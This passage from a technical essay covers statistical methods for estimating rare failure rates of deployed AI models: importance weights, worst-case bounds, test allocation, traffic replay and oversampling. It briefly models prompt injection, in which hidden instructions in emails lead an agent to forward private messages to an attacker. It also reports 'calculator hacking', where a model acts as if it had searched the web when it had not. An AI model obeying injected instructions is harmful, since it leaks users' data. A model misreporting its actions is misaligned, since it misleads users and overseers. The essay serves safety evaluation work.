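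Choosing $L$ is hard. The data can show that a value is too small but not that it is large enough, because the rate may change much faster where nobody has tested. In another of their experiments, on yeast data, an $L$ of 1 conflicted with the fitted model in nearly every sample of 2,000 or more, so that value was too small. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the decision and asking which values of $L$ would support it. For example, one of the new rules they studied was sure to get a click rate of at least 4.5% if $L$ was no more than 0.5.

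They also warn that the method may be of little use for categories, because average outcomes can differ greatly between them. The company's contexts are categories. If it sets the distance between any two of them to 1, choosing $L$ amounts to choosing a maximum failure rate for the email agent. The largest difference between tested contexts is 90 per 100,000, from 10 in general chat to 100 in medical advice. Using this as $L$ would limit the agent to 100 per 100,000 and the overall rate to 26.8. Allowing the agent to fail on 1% of requests would require an $L$ of 990, eleven times the largest observed difference.

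Smoothness is more plausible for a numerical property such as conversation length. If the tests stop at 20 messages and some conversations reach 25, the failure rate may not change much between those lengths. A company might instead assume only that longer conversations fail at least as often as shorter ones. This would raise the lower end of the range of possible failure rates for the untested conversations but leave the upper end at 100%, so it wouldn't support a safety claim.

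### Limiting the claim to tested contexts

The company can avoid assumptions about the agent by limiting its claim to the tested contexts, where the self-normalized rate is 26.2 per 100,000.

Medical researchers often limit their claims in a similar way. Liu and colleagues describe an influential rule that Crump and colleagues proposed in 2009 for comparing treated and untreated people. It excludes anyone whose probability of treatment, given their characteristics, is below some value $\alpha$ or above $1-\alpha$. We can apply the rule here by mixing equal numbers of test cases and traffic requests, then replacing the probability of treatment with the probability that a request is a test case. For context $i$, that probability is $1/(1+w_i)$, which is 25% for general chat, 56% for coding, 98% for hostile requests, 6% for medical advice and zero for the email agent.

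With $\alpha$ at 10%, only general chat and coding would remain. They make up 83.2% of traffic and have a combined failure rate of 12 per 100,000. The company could report a rate less than half the original, mainly because the rule excludes medical advice. The new figure is accurate for the traffic it covers, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it for the overall rate.

Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025) try to change the target less in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*. Their weights make the treated and untreated groups match the full population on as many properties as possible, and match only each other on the rest. The estimated effect still applies to the full population if the remaining properties don't influence how well the treatment works.

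A company comparing two versions of its assistant could reason the same way if it believed that the difference in their failure rates didn't depend on which tools a request used. But the failure rate of a single version involves no comparison, so ignoring tools would mean assuming that they don't affect failures at all.

Manski says that researchers who switch to a question they can answer precisely "sacrifice relevance for certitude". This criticism applies if the company reports 26.2 and lets readers assume it covers all traffic. An honest claim would add that the email agent is untested and gets 0.8% of traffic, which is 8,000 requests a day if the total is a million. Readers need both the name and the size of the excluded context, because 0.8% of small talk would worry them much less than 0.8% of requests to a tool that can send messages.

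Limiting the claim to tested contexts doesn't stop people from using the agent in untested ones. The company could withhold the agent from those contexts until it has tested them, and the narrower claim would then cover all of the agent's traffic.

### Extrapolating with a model or simulation

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, compare limiting the claim to the people tested with using outside knowledge to fill the gap. In their example, a clinic wants to know whether more patients would get tested for sexually transmitted infections if it texted them an offer of a self-sampling kit than if it invited them to walk in. They used a real trial of 2,063 people but removed all the women, which left 1,016 men. Of these men, 53% of those offered a kit got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those invited to walk in. They simulated the clinic's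 patients, 57% of whom were women.

They tried three solutions. The first answered the question for men only, and the second ignored gender. Both overestimated the benefit for the clinic as a whole, because the kits worked better for men. The third kept the statistical model for men and added a simulation model to adjust its predictions for women. The adjustments were a range of plausible values from outside the trial data.

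| Outside knowledge about women | Result for the whole clinic |
|---|---|
| No difference from men, with certainty | Nearly the same overestimate as the first two solutions |
| Probably little difference, but unsure | Less precise, though kits still looked better |
| Accurate | Nearly the same estimate as with the women's data, but less precise |
| Wrong direction | Overestimate |

Zivich and colleagues took the accurate knowledge from the women they had removed, so that row is a best case. A real clinic would have to rely on other studies or expert opinion, and it couldn't tell from its own data whether the third or fourth row applied. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) extends the approach to gaps in a numerical property, using a comparison of HIV treatments.

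Zivich and colleagues argue that their method looks more complicated than the first two solutions but makes weaker assumptions. Ignoring gender, or applying the men's result to everyone, amounts to using a simulation model whose adjustment is always zero. Their method can also reproduce the worst-case bounds by predicting first that no women get tested and then that all women do.

The company could simulate the steps that lead to a failure. Suppose email requests make up 0.8% of traffic, 1 in 1,000 of them involves a message with hidden instructions, and the agent follows those instructions 10% of the time. That causes 10 failures per 100,000 email requests. If other mistakes, such as writing to the wrong person, cause another 100, the agent adds about 0.9 failures per 100,000 requests to the overall rate. If attackers discover the agent and 1 in 20 email requests involves such a message,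 it adds 4.8. The company can use the simulation to find which assumption matters most, but not to predict how many attackers there will be.

The company could also put a probability distribution on the agent's failure rate in untested contexts. Suppose its engineers think this rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, with each tenfold range equally likely. The average overall rate is then 38 per 100,000. If they raise the upper limit to 100%, the average rises to 113 per 100,000. The test results provide no evidence about that upper limit, so reporting either average without its distribution would be misleading.

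Li (2026), in *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes*, uses a second, less reliable dataset to fill gaps in experimental data. The paper's example estimates how crop rotation affects maize yields in the American Midwest. Field experiments covered only 11 locations, with none in Indiana or Michigan, but satellite estimates of yields covered the whole region. Li first estimates the effect everywhere from the satellite data, then uses a regression to correct these estimates against the experiments, and finally averages the corrected estimates over the region. The result is right for the whole region if the correction that works near the experiments also works elsewhere.

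User complaints could serve the same purpose as the satellite data. Suppose the tested contexts have about two failures for every complaint, and the email agent draws 150 complaints per 100,000 requests. The agent's predicted failure rate is then 300 per 100,000, which adds 2.4 per 100,000 to the overall rate. This assumes that users notice and report the agent's failures as often as other failures. They might not, because the agent could forward private messages to an attacker without leaving any sign that its user would see.

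### Are worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

The most common objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to use. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested in 1954 a worst-case calculation for unanswered surveys, but Cochran later thought the resulting bounds too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees that such bounds are often uninteresting in practice, since those on a treatment's effect often include zero.

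The objection is right that nobody should expect the email agent to fail every time. Even Manski and Molinari thought it too pessimistic to act as if nothing were known about untested people. But the range narrows from 26 to 826 down to 26 to 34 only because the company assumes that the agent fails on at most 1% of requests. Manski argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and a reader who doubts this assumption has no reason to accept 34 as the upper limit. The company should therefore also report the worst-case range, so that readers can see how much of the precision comes from the assumption.

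A company can still use a wide range to make a decision if it works backward from what it needs to show. Suppose it must keep the overall rate below 100 per 100,000. The upper limit for the tested contexts is 93, which leaves 7 for the email agent, so the agent must fail on less than about 0.9% of its requests. If the agent is assumed to fail on 1%, the overall upper limit is just above 100, even though the estimate of 34 is well below it.

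Decision theory also offers rules for choosing without a single best estimate, and Manski discusses two of them. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from what would have been the best choice in hindsight.

Suppose the company thinks the email agent is useful enough to justify up to 40 extra failures per 100,000 requests. If the agent never fails, holding it back wastes a benefit worth 40 failures. If it always fails, launching it causes 800 failures, a net loss of 760. Under maximin, the company would hold the agent back. Under minimax regret, it would also choose this over a full launch, but it would choose a partial launch if that were possible. Releasing the agent to a share $\delta$ of users wastes $40(1-\delta)$ if the agent never fails and loses $760\,\delta$ if it always fails. The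 larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $\delta = 5\%$.

With this limited launch, the agent would receive 0.04% of traffic, and the worst-case range would shrink to between 26 and 66 per 100,000. The company would also get some real email requests to grade. The right share of users depends on how the company values the agent, whether it counts a leaked inbox as no worse than a bad chat reply, and what failure rate it assumes. If the company is confident that the agent fails on at most 10% of requests, the same calculation leads to a launch to half of its users. If it is confident that the failure rate is at most 5%, a full launch can't turn out worse than holding the agent back.

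## Collecting test data so that the weights stay small

If the company can choose new tests rather than rely only on the 100,000 it already ran, it can reduce the largest weights directly. This avoids the bias of trimming and requires no assumption about untested contexts.

### Moving tests between contexts

With $w_i = p_i N/n_i$, the variance of the weighted rate becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) \approx \sum_i \frac{p_i^2\, r_i}{n_i} .$$

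Medical advice contributes 91% of this sum because it makes up 15% of traffic but has only 1,000 tests. If the company replaces 9,000 of its hostile tests with medical ones, the medical weight falls from 15 to 1.5, and the standard error falls from 15.7 to 6.6 per 100,000. The hostile weight rises from 0.02 to 0.024, so the company loses almost no precision there.

One more test in context $i$ lowers the variance by about $p_i^2 r_i/n_i^2$. If this saving is larger in one context than in another, the company should move a test to the first. At the best split the savings are all equal, which means

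$$n_i \propto p_i\sqrt{r_i} .$$

This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If two contexts have equal traffic and one fails four times as often, it should get twice as many tests as the other. The table compares four ways of dividing 100,000 tests among the four tested contexts. The last column gives the 95% upper bound for those contexts if every test passed.

| Split | Chat | Coding | Hostile | Medical | Largest weight | Standard error, per 100,000 | Bound with no failures, per 100,000 |
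|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20,000 | 29,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 15.7 | 44.9 |
| 9,000 moved to medical | 20,000 | 29,000 | 41,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Matching traffic | 60,484 | 23,387 | 1,008 | 15,121 | 0.99 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Neyman | 42,535 | 21,596 | 2,242 | 33,627 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Moving 9,000 tests achieves most of the possible improvement. To reach a relative error of 10%, the company would need about 3.6 million tests with the current split, 385,000 with a split that matches traffic, and 294,000 with Neyman's split.

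Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that the company doesn't know, but moderate errors in them do little harm. If the true medical rate were 20 per 100,000 instead of 100, the split in the table would give a standard error of 3.8, compared with 3.6 for the best split. If it were 300, the figures would be 5.8 and 5.6. An observed rate of zero is a much bigger problem. If the one medical failure had not occurred, the formula would assign no tests to medical advice. The company should therefore put a plausible minimum rate into the formula for every context.

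If the company expects no failures, it should test each context in proportion to its share of traffic, because the bound depends only on the largest weight when there are no failures. Either split leaves few hostile tests. The company may still want 50,000 hostile tests to study attacks, but they do almost nothing to improve its estimate of the overall failure rate.

### Fifty-four tests of the email agent

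The untested email agent accounts for 800 of the 845 per 100,000 in the zero-failure bound for all traffic, so even a few email tests would lower the bound considerably. The bound depends on the context with the lowest ratio of tests to traffic share. That ratio is 6,667 for medical advice. The email agent has a traffic share of 0.008, so it would need $6{,}667 \times 0.008 = 53.3$ tests to match that ratio, and 54 are enough.

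| Email tests, all passed | Upper bound for all traffic, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 845 |
| 10 | 240 |
| 27 | 89 |
| 54 or more | 44.9 |

Running more than 54 email tests won't lower the bound unless the company also adds medical tests. To lower the bound to 10 per 100,000, it would need 4,494 medical tests and 240 email tests in total. Its other contexts already have enough tests.

The 54 tests are just as useful with the company's actual 58 failures. If all 54 passed, the medical weight would still be the largest, so the gamma interval's upper limit for all traffic would fall from 893 to 93 per 100,000.

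The email agent could still be unsafe. An agent that fails on 1% of requests would pass all 54 tests 58% of the time, and the 95% upper limit on its own failure rate after passing them would be 5.4%. The tests are enough for the overall bound only because the agent has so little traffic. The tests also have to resemble real use, both in what users ask the agent to do and in the messages it reads.

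### Extra tests for uncertain traffic shares

An evaluation set that matches today's traffic can become badly mismatched after a small change in a rare context's share of traffic. If a context has a share $p$ of both tests and traffic, and its traffic share rises by $\Delta p$, its weight rises from 1 to $1 + \Delta p/p$. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a class of reactor incident that engineers expect once per million demands, with an uncertainty of 100 per million. In that case, the bound on the failure rate could rise about a hundredfold.

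They recommend adding $N\,\Delta p$ tests to such a class. In their example, 3,000 tests are divided among five classes, one of which has only six. If any one class can gain 10 percentage points, the bound can grow by a factor of 40. Adding 300 tests to the smallest class reduces that factor to 2.3, and the second-smallest class then becomes the weak point. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes, 1,500 in all, keeps the original bound.

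The engineers could instead set a minimum number of tests per class, which would take fewer tests. They need 4,600 tests to show, with 99% confidence, that the system fails at most once per 1,000 demands. With 50 very rare classes, a minimum of five tests per class would add at most 250.

The company's requirements are smaller because its bound is already loose. By Bishop and Povyakalo's reasoning, its 100,000 tests are equivalent to 6,667 tests that match traffic, since the rest are surplus in contexts other than medical advice. If the email agent might grow from 0.8% to 1.8% of traffic, the company would need 120 tests of it instead of 54 to keep the bound at 44.9.

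They also consider what to do when testers know only that no class will exceed some share $p_{\max}$. To keep the overall rate below a target $R^*$ with confidence $1-\alpha$, each class then needs

$$n_i = \frac{p_{\max}}{R^*}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

tests without a failure. Suppose the company wants a bound of 50 per 100,000 and is sure that none of its five contexts will exceed 60% of traffic. It needs about 3,600 tests in each, or 18,000 in total. Half of its current tests are in a context with 1% of traffic, so 18,000 evenly spread tests would protect it better against changes in traffic than the 100,000 it has.

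### Replaying a random sample of traffic

The company can also draw its test cases at random from recent traffic, so that every case has a weight of 1. Williams and colleagues tested this approach on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade that reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After each release, they graded real replies the same way and compared the rates.

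OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large rate changes mentioned earlier (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for hard prompts. Nine of those cases came from releases that Williams and colleagues analyzed in retrospect, and nobody can know before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 changes, large and small, replay was right 20 times and hard prompts 16 times.

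For GPT-5.4, they registered three predictions in advance:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay forecasts rates better than assuming that the previous model's rates will continue | Not supported: better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66) |
| Replay forecasts rates better than hard prompts do | Better in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047), after a late correction |
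| No new kind of misbehavior occurs more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies | Consistent: an audit of production found none |

They updated the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found mistakes in the figures for both comparison methods. Correcting these made replay look worse, and they say the second result no longer counts as confirmation. The third assumes that their audit finds any new misbehavior that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

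Replay failed to beat the previous model's rates partly because many rates barely changed. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company that expects its new model to behave much like the old one may therefore forecast equally well with last month's failure rate.

The largest error involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but production had 35.2, or 21 times as many. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations as well as on those of its predecessor. Any difference between production and the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations must come from imperfect replay, such as tools that respond differently, while any difference between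 the two replays must come from a change in traffic. Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors, including this one. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Importance weights can correct only for the change in traffic, not for imperfect replay, which violates the equal-rates assumption. Williams and colleagues suspect that the replay was imperfect mainly because it ran on different software from production, and they have since fixed this.

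They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. This suggests replaying the most recent traffic rather than sampling from a long period, although the model's instructions changed during each deployment, which makes the comparison less certain.

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production traffic. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, and without it the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor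 of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance. A company without its own traffic could start with WildChat, but the collection would contain nothing like the email agent.

A random sample is also a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. They propose oversampling for such failures, but this would still miss failures caused by new abilities that the model doesn't use in old conversations.

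### Oversampling risky requests with known probabilities

When testers choose the probability of drawing each request, they know its weight exactly, so they don't have to estimate traffic shares or train a classifier to tell tests from traffic. They need only a rough guess at which requests are risky. A bad guess makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as every request has some chance of being drawn.

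*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube used this approach to measure how many of its videos broke its rules. Random samples often contained no violations of the rarer rules. YouTube already had a classifier that scored each video, so it sampled videos at each score in proportion to that score's normal share multiplied by the square root of its violation rate. This is Neyman's rule with scores in place of contexts. If videos with high scores break the rules 100 times as often as those with low scores, YouTube samples them at ten times the rate.

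The violation rate at each score has to be estimated from past data, which may contain no violations at low scores. A rule that treats the observed rate as the true rate would then never sample low-scoring videos again. Violations among them would go undetected, and uploaders who learned to evade the classifier would add more.

Liu recommends a remedy called defensive sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the share of request $x$ in traffic and $q(x)$ its share in the risk-based sample. Testers draw from a mixture of the two:

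$$q_\lambda(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,q(x), \qquad \frac{p(x)}{q_\lambda(x)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda} .$$

The limit holds because each request's share of the mixture is at least $\lambda$ times its share of the traffic. Liu suggests a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

Suppose the company uses 20,000 of its 100,000 tests for random traffic and keeps its current mix for the rest. No weight could then exceed 5. Medical advice would have about 3,800 tests and the email agent about 160. The standard error for the contexts already tested would fall from 15.7 to 8.7 per 100,000, even though four-fifths of the tests follow the old plan. If none of the 20,000 random requests failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 15 per 100,000 for all traffic, including contexts that the company never thought to list.

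Defensive sampling limits the weights, but the reported standard error can still be too small. In one of Liu's simulations, the expected number of low-risk violations in a sample of 10,000 was 6.7. About a third of the time the sample contained five or fewer, and the reported standard error was then at least 9% too small. Oversampling risky videos makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer low-risk videos in the sample.

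*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest, which has run daily for over a year. It estimates what fraction of views go to content that breaks a given rule. An item's chance of being sampled depends on its number of views and its risk score, and a small added constant keeps that chance above zero. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk scores increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6.0, 10.8 or 11.4, depending on the rule. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate.

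Pinterest's estimates can still depend on a few heavily weighted items, particularly for the rarest violations. An item with many views and a low risk score is rarely sampled, but it gets a large weight when it is. The small constant keeps the probability of sampling such items above zero, but in Pinterest's published simulation it is only one in a million. An item with a score near zero would therefore be about a million times less likely to be sampled than an equally popular item with a score of 1. A constant that small would give no practical protection against violations the classifier fails to recognize.

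Automatic labeling lets testers grade far more cases, but its errors can easily exceed a rare failure rate. Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction. If the labeler catches a fraction $s$ of violations and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of acceptable items, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f} .$$

Suppose the company's labeler catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 50 in 100,000 good replies. It would flag about 71 per 100,000 replies overall, and the formula would recover the true failure rate of 26. If the labeler wrongly flagged 60 in 100,000 good replies but the company believed the figure was 50, the corrected rate would be 38. To measure $f$, the rate of wrongly flagged good replies, that precisely, people would have to check about 50,000 good replies. Pinterest prefers to monitor the labeler's two error rates instead of routinely applying the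 correction.

### Learning where failures occur

Testers without a risk classifier can learn where to look from early failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried this on school math problems. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates by varying the names and numbers. To remove one-off mistakes, they had a model answer each version several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong.

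The remaining failures were concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used this concentration by sampling in ten rounds. They started with all versions equally likely and, after each round, shifted probability toward the names and numbers that had appeared in failures. Finally, they mixed the result with the original distribution, giving the original a share $\lambda$ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, so no weight could exceed 10.

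The savings varied widely. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling when each result was the majority of 16 answers. With a majority of eight answers it needed 2.8 times fewer, and with four it saved almost nothing. Most of the other factors were between one and five. More protection also reduces the largest savings, since raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the factor from 156 to 83.

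These results may be somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues reported savings only for settings whose 99% confidence intervals had close to the right coverage, and a tester who doesn't know the true rate couldn't check that. They also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study.

Their method can't learn about a type of failure that never appears in the early rounds. Suppose such a failure affects 1 in 100,000 inputs and the learned distribution avoids those inputs. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, a sample of 100,000 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time, compared with 63% for plain random sampling. Mixing keeps the estimate right on average, but about 90% of samples would miss these failures. The method also measures failures over equally likely versions of a problem. To estimate a deployment rate, testers would need to know how often users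 ask each version.

### Sampling replies from a model that fails more often

Testers can also use output weights, described earlier, to reweight bad replies from a modified model that fails more often.

Angell and colleagues showed why a single reply per request can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it instead generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

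Angell and colleagues compared their reweighted estimates with direct sampling only for requests where the 10,000 direct samples contained at least one harmful reply, so the comparison provides no evidence about the rarest failures. For one excluded request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply at five in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

Mixing in the real model limits the weights less in Angell and colleagues' method than in Kim and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues mix whole inputs, so each weight is at most $1/\lambda$. Angell and colleagues mix at every word fragment of the reply, so each fragment can multiply the weight by up to $1/\lambda$. Every possible reply still has some chance of being sampled, but that chance can be extremely small.

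They also predicted the highest probability of a harmful reply among many new requests. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful reply is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and their predictions for the other 70% were accurate. Both groups came from the same pool, so this test needed no reweighting. For a real deployment, $F$ would have to describe the requests that users send.

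*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* is a harder test of reweighting. ALE also samples from a modified model, but for its main estimate it measures the failure rate at one degree of modification, estimates how quickly the logarithm of that rate changes with the degree of modification, and extrapolates linearly to the unmodified model. Of 41 such estimates, each from about 1,000 labeled replies, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. ALE then reweights the same failures as a cross-check.

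The table shows five of its 12 results for longer pieces of code, where a failure means the code is insecure. "Overlap" is the share of the real model's failures for which the modified model produced the same program.

| Direct count, per 100,000 | Overlap | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
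| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

With high overlap, reweighting was the more accurate method. With no overlap, its estimate was 77 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in another, where a single rare failure had most of the total weight. The 95% interval for the first case ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so it did not reveal the error. Testers can't calculate the overlap without the direct count that these methods are meant to avoid. They can compare the two estimates and treat a large disagreement as a warning, but in the third row both are far too low. These results all come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

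### Copying promising replies from the real model

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many replies from the real model instead of a modified one and pause them at fixed points. They copy the partial replies that seem more likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. Each group of similar partial replies keeps its total weight, so if four copies replace a group's only reply, each copy has a quarter of the original weight. The final estimate is right on average even if the guesses about which replies are likely to fail are poor.

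The method is still very noisy when the guesses are poor. On a task with a failure rate of 1.24 per 100,000, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Angell and colleagues' method gave zero in 11% of runs, and one of the best versions did so in about 3%. This version's estimates averaged 1.29 per 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2.0, so a single run could easily be far off. It was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

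The method has a clearer advantage when testers later broaden their definition of failure. In one experiment, a broader definition raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Reusing the old samples, one version of the new method estimated 28.5, while Angell and colleagues' method estimated 12.1 because its sampling had targeted the original failures and rarely produced the new ones.

Whether these reply-sampling methods would help the company depends on how its failures are distributed across requests. Suppose 1 in 100 medical requests has a 10% chance of a dangerous reply and the rest have no chance of one, which gives the example's rate of 100 per 100,000 medical requests. Measuring the failure probability of each of the 1,000 medical requests precisely would then cut the overall standard error from 15.7 to 6.6 per 100,000, as much as adding 9,000 medical tests would. If instead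 1 in 1,000 medical requests always fails and the rest never do, repeated sampling would leave the standard error at 15.7, and the company would need to test more medical requests to reduce it.
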